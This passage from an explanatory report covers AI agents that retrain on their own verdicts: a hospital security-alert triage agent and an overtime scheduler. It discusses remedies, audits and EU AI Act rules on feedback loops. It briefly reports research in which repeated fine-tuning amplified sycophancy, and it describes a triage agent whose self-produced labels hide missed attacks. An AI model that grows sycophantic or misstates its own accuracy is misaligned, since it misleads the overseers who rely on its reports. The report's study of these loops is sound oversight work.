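For triage, the most effective rule would mean discarding every alert the AI closed, since those closures contain the corrupted labels. The error-rate adjustment would work by assuming that

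recorded attack rate = (1 − miss rate) × true attack rate.

In the hospital's archive, 0.4% of backup-account alerts are labeled as attacks. If seeded tests show a 60% miss rate, the true rate is 0.4% ÷ 0.4 = 1%. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify the missed attacks or show whether they have anything in common.

Updating less often gave little protection when engineers kept all the old data. Adam and colleagues compared updates after every 500, 1,000 and 2,500 cases and found no significant difference in that setting. When each model learned only from a sliding window of recent cases, frequent updates did significantly more harm, because the window eventually contained none of the original labels.

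Training on old data also has a drawback, since the model learns about software that the organisation no longer uses. A SOC could reduce this problem by removing outdated harmless examples and keeping all independently labelled attacks.

### Restarting from the original language model

For a language model, the starting point of each update also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each version on the previous version's answers. In one experiment they used preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The favoured answers came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model.

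Traits often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each round of training continued from the previous version of the model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the growth stopped after the second round.

Ordinary fine-tuning with restarts rarely strengthened a trait, doing so in 12 of 270 runs in the experiments on free-form documents. But given enough examples, a trait could persist at about the same level for at least 20 rounds. A restart may therefore stop a triage agent's blind spot from growing but not remove it. Restarting also requires engineers to store all the training data and repeat the training each time. The experiments used small and medium-sized models, and none of the traits concerned security.

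### Testing an update before release

A test before release can stop an update that misses more attacks, but labelling enough alerts takes a lot of work. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that when two versions give the same verdict on a case, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling it can't show which version is better. People therefore need to label only the disagreements. In tests that needed labels, this method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random. For 56% of harmless updates, the two versions agreed so often that the method approved the new one without any labels.

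That shortcut is unsafe for rare attacks if the test measures overall accuracy. If the versions disagree on ten of 10,000 alerts, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, but those ten alerts could be the only attacks. A SOC should label every alert on which the versions disagree, count missed attacks separately and continue its random audits.

### Lessons from recommender systems

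The research on recommender systems doesn't show which remedy is best. Stoecker and colleagues classify the methods in their 24 studies without ranking them. Seventeen studies changed how the model learns, for example by giving some examples more weight. Only seven of the 24 measured both fairness and performance, while 13 measured performance alone. The field also has no widely used simulator for comparing methods. An earlier survey they cite found that 115 of 127 studies had tested their remedies without updating the model.

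One of the 24 studies shows why repeated rounds matter. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. At first, majority members had 30% more connections on average, and after 2,500 steps without intervention they had 60% more.

The researchers then made the system recommend members of both groups at equal rates. The majority's share of recommendations fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly, because majority members asked for recommendations more often and were more likely to connect. Minority members ended with about two more connections each than they would have had otherwise.

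*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no fairness intervention helps in every system, because the effect depends on how the feedback works. If a SOC gives every type of alert the same share of analyst time, the miss rate could still rise for attacks that are harder to recognise. That rate is the one to measure, because equal shares might look fair on a dashboard even while it rises.

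### The danger of freezing a model

Never retraining a model stops bias from feeding back through its training labels, but attackers and software continue to change. In the ADAPT experiments, a detector that was never retrained missed about two thirds of the newest Android malware. An attacker can also look for methods that a frozen detector misses and keep using them.

However, updating on everything can be worse than freezing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared four ways for an agent to choose which past cases to keep as examples:

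| Cases the agent kept | Intrusion detection | Health-record queries | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial set | 60.3% | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every case | 60.0% | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Cases approved by a language model | 60.7% | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Cases with correct results | 63.3% | 38.9% | 50.9% |

In all three tasks, the fixed set did better than keeping every case, and keeping only correct cases did better than the fixed set. The difference was small for intrusion detection. Keeping the cases that a language model approved gave mixed results, and for driving it was worse than adding nothing. The researchers used the known answers to identify correct cases, so a SOC would need reliable human checks to get the same benefit.

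The objection to freezing is therefore a good reason to keep the model learning, but not from unchecked verdicts. A SOC can stop automatically retraining the model on its own closures and still add independently labelled alerts and new detection rules written by engineers. The system will adapt more slowly because people have to supply the labels. In the meantime, the SOC can send alerts from unfamiliar software to analysts, which limits missed attacks but adds to the analysts' workload.

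### After the drift is confirmed

Once monitoring confirms the drift, the SOC should stop automatic closure for the affected alert types and stop the agent from reading recent closures. Engineers then test archived versions on the independently labelled reference set to find the most recent one that performs acceptably. They need to restore that version's instructions and stored history along with the model. The restored version may know less about recent software and attacks, so analysts should expect more false alarms and check its closures more often.

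The old labels also need correcting before anyone tests a replacement. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated system for credit cases. After a supervisor changes the interpretation of a rule, the old labels make a correct update look like a mistake. In the paper's solution, compliance staff write the new interpretation as a program that relabels past cases from their stored facts.

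A SOC can do the same when the logs contain the deciding fact. If engineers learn that a computer belonged to an intruder, a program can find every sign-in from it and correct the labels. For the other backup-account alerts, somebody still has to ask the administrator.

Relabelling a small part of the data may be enough to repair a model. In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), updating models with at most 5% of the cases flagged as drifting made them significantly more reliable. However, alerts usually need an analyst to label them, while in code optimisation a program can often find the right answer by trying more options.

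Analysts can rarely reopen every closed alert. An agent that closes 1,000 alerts a day closes 90,000 in 90 days, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours. If the restored version would have escalated 2.5% of them, analysts can start with those 2,250, which would take 375 hours. They should prioritize alerts that share an account or computer with a confirmed attack, and those whose logs will soon be deleted.

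They also need a blind audit of the rest, because the restored version misses some kinds of attack too. Even if an audit of 3,000 closures found no attacks, as many as 88 could remain among the others, at the usual 95% confidence level. Analysts should send any attack they find straight to the incident team, since the intruder may still have access.

The overtime agent has no closed cases to reopen for units that nobody visited. The hospital now has to send investigators to those units, and some of the evidence may already be gone.

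## What the law asks of systems that learn from their own output

A SOC that audits closed alerts or gives less weight to its agent's labels mostly does so by choice. The main legal rule on feedback loops is one sentence in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose strictest requirements cover "high-risk" AI systems. The sentence won't apply before December 2027, and even then it probably won't cover the hospital's triage agent.

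### Article 15(4)

Article 15 of the Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The sentence on feedback loops is in its fourth paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces. It covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, have two duties:

- They must remove the risk that "possibly biased outputs" shape what the system later takes in, or at least make that risk as small as they can.
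- They must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

This wording applies to all three ways a verdict can return to a model, but it sets no measurable standard. The article doesn't define a biased output or require labels that are independent of the system. A provider could give model-written labels a weight of 0.3 and call that appropriate, and a regulator could reply that 0.1 was possible. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a figure based on the model's own labels would be as misleading there as on a dashboard.

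Article 15 deals with feedback loops separately from outsiders who manipulate training data. The distinction matters because, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. As worded, this rule doesn't extend to feedback loops, so a provider would still have to deal with a detector whose own biased outputs corrupt its training data.

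*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance and identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions. A feedback loop that gradually leads a triage system to label attacks as harmless may not look like a disruption, because the system's recorded performance stays good.

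### When a system "continues to learn"

The Act doesn't define this phrase. A detector that adjusts its parameters after every file clearly continues to learn, but other designs are harder to classify.

| How the system changes | Why it might count as learning | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain it each month on its own closures | Its outputs shape every new version | Each version is fixed, and people decide when to replace it |
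| Software rewrites the agent's instructions from recent tickets | The agent's behaviour adapts automatically | The language model's parameters stay the same |
| The agent looks up past verdicts | Monday's verdict changes how it handles Thursday's alert | It only reads a database, as an analyst would |

The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties, support a broad reading. Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which an agent arguably does when it reads last month's closures. The purpose of Article 15(4) also supports the broad reading, since a stored verdict that an agent later reads is an output influencing future input. Courts haven't ruled on the question because Article 15(4) doesn't apply yet.

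Monthly retraining probably falls under a second rule, Article 10, in any case. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A ticket archive that an agent reads while working is not obviously any of these kinds of data, so the legal position of the history route is the least certain.

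The 2026 amendment repeats the phrase about outputs and inputs in a new Article 4a. The article lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This permission extends to AI systems that are not high-risk, but the article creates no duty to look for bias in those systems.

### Human oversight and monitoring after release

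Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment misjudged how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept a wrong verdict.

Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short when an intrusion is discovered a year after it happened.

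Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data can come from deployers. If a hospital sends its ticket archive, the provider may check the system against labels influenced by the system's own output. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use that guidance to recommend blind audits or other sources of independent labels.

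### Dates of application

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment left Article 15(4) unchanged. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some employment and emergency systems. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

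The amendment did not postpone the article on monitoring after release. But that article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for how far they must reduce a feedback loop. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers them to existing international documents, such as ISO/IEC TS 25058, for evaluating robustness in general.

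If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules cover that model only after its design changes significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether a system's continual retraining on its own results counts as a design change. A staff scheduler released in November 2027 could therefore drift for years without coming under Article 15(4). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

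### Whether alert triage is high-risk

Cybersecurity is not one of the eight areas in Annex III. The closest entry covers safety components in critical infrastructure, which means digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals.

A triage agent at a water company would probably fall outside the entry too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity from the entry. One of its examples is a system that supports the detection of unauthorised access, much like alert triage. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which would include intruders.

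The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. If the water company's agent can also shut down pumps when it suspects an attack, a wrong decision could interrupt the water supply or damage equipment. The Commission published its draft in May, before the amendment changed the definition of a safety component. Under the amended Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". An agent that controls pumps might meet that test, whereas one that only closes tickets has a much weaker connection to physical harm.

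Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft also treats cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope under the product-safety rules. For example, an intrusion detector built into a medical device might qualify, but a separate agent in a SOC is not part of such a product.

Triage could also become high-risk through its effect on employees. The employment entry in Annex III covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers' behaviour, and the draft gives employee risk profiling as an example. It exempts systems that an employer uses only to protect company assets. A SOC's system for checking whether a staff account is behaving oddly would normally be exempt, but it could lose the exemption if the SOC gave managers each employee's risk score for use in appraisals.

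These interpretations could change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that even the final version will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

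### Whether staff allocation is high-risk

The employment entry also covers AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The hospital's overtime agent divides shifts between the clinics and the laboratories according to recorded incidents. It assesses units, not people, so this part of the entry probably doesn't apply.

The answer changes if the agent also chooses who works each shift. The European Commission gives the example of a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept offered shifts, then assigns the most important shifts to the highest-ranked workers. That system is high-risk and doesn't qualify for the Act's exemptions for minor tasks. It could also create its own selection loop, because workers who get fewer important shifts have fewer chances to improve their ratings.

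The task-allocation rule does not cover choosing people by availability, professional qualifications or distance from the job. But an agent that decides which staff earn overtime might still be high-risk, even if it considers only who is free, because the same entry separately covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship. EU employment law lists overtime arrangements and pay among the essential aspects of a job, and the draft guidelines refer to that list.

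| What the agent does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Divides shifts between hospital units by recorded incidents | Not high-risk |
| Picks staff by availability or qualifications | Outside the task-allocation rule, with some doubt where overtime pay is at stake |
| Ranks staff by punctuality, ratings or acceptance of shifts | High-risk |
| Classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances | High-risk |
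| Predicts which districts will have the most crime | Probably not high-risk |

A provider can't avoid the classification by splitting the agent into modules. If one module ranks staff, another divides shifts between units, and their joint output decides the rota, they count as a single system under the draft. Article 15(4) would then also cover the loop between units. Having a manager approve each rota would not remove the classification either, because that depends on the system's purpose.

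Annex III lists AI that evaluates emergency calls, sets dispatch priorities for police, fire and ambulance services, or triages emergency patients. If such a system continues to learn, its provider must deal with the feedback loop that can form when no crew checks a call rated as minor. The entry would not normally cover an agent that sends computer investigators to a hospital unit, because such investigators are not an emergency first response service.

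Predictive policing that forecasts where crime will happen may fall outside the list. The law-enforcement entries mainly concern the reliability of evidence and individuals, such as possible victims and offenders. A system that sends police to emergency calls comes under the dispatch entry, but one that plans routine patrols from past crime records doesn't clearly fit that entry or the law-enforcement ones.

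### Rules outside the AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned updates without new applications. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for retraining and testing, and the risks. It also recommends explaining how the manufacturer will establish the correct answers for its data, which addresses the label route more directly than the AI Act does. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its authorised plan generally needs new permission.

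Similarly, if a provider describes planned learning in its first assessment under the AI Act, the resulting changes don't require a new assessment. Neither procedure helps with the hospital's triage agent, which is not a medical device and probably not high-risk.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) applies to any AI system, including both of the hospital's agents. It recommends monitoring systems while they are in use and planning for drift, but it is voluntary and sets no limits on error rates.

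National laws implementing the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive require many hospitals to handle security incidents and assess whether their protective measures work. A regulator could therefore ask how a hospital knows that its triage agent catches attacks. NIS2 doesn't prescribe a test, so if the agent scores well against labels it produced itself, that might satisfy a regulator who didn't ask where the labels came from.

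| Rule | Binding? | Alert triage | Overtime agent | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | From December 2027 at the earliest | Probably not covered | Covered if it ranks staff and continues to learn | Reduce feedback loops as far as possible |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Covered at many hospitals | No specific rule | Assess whether security measures work |
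| FDA change plans | Yes, for authorised devices | Not covered | Not covered | Follow the agreed method for updates |
| NIST framework | No | Covered | Covered | Monitor the system and plan for drift |

### What remains unregulated

None of these rules requires a SOC to measure its agent's miss rate on independent labels, or to record whether a person or the agent reached each verdict. An agent that only moves overtime between units is probably not subject to any binding rule on feedback loops. The AI Act already requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and this duty applies to both of the hospital's agents. Before the 2026 amendment softened the duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

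The hospital could fill some of these gaps by contract. According to the Commission's draft, organisations may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when the Act doesn't oblige them to. The hospital could require its vendor to mark the agent's own verdicts in the ticket history, keep them out of training unless a person has checked them independently, and report results from seeded tests before each update.
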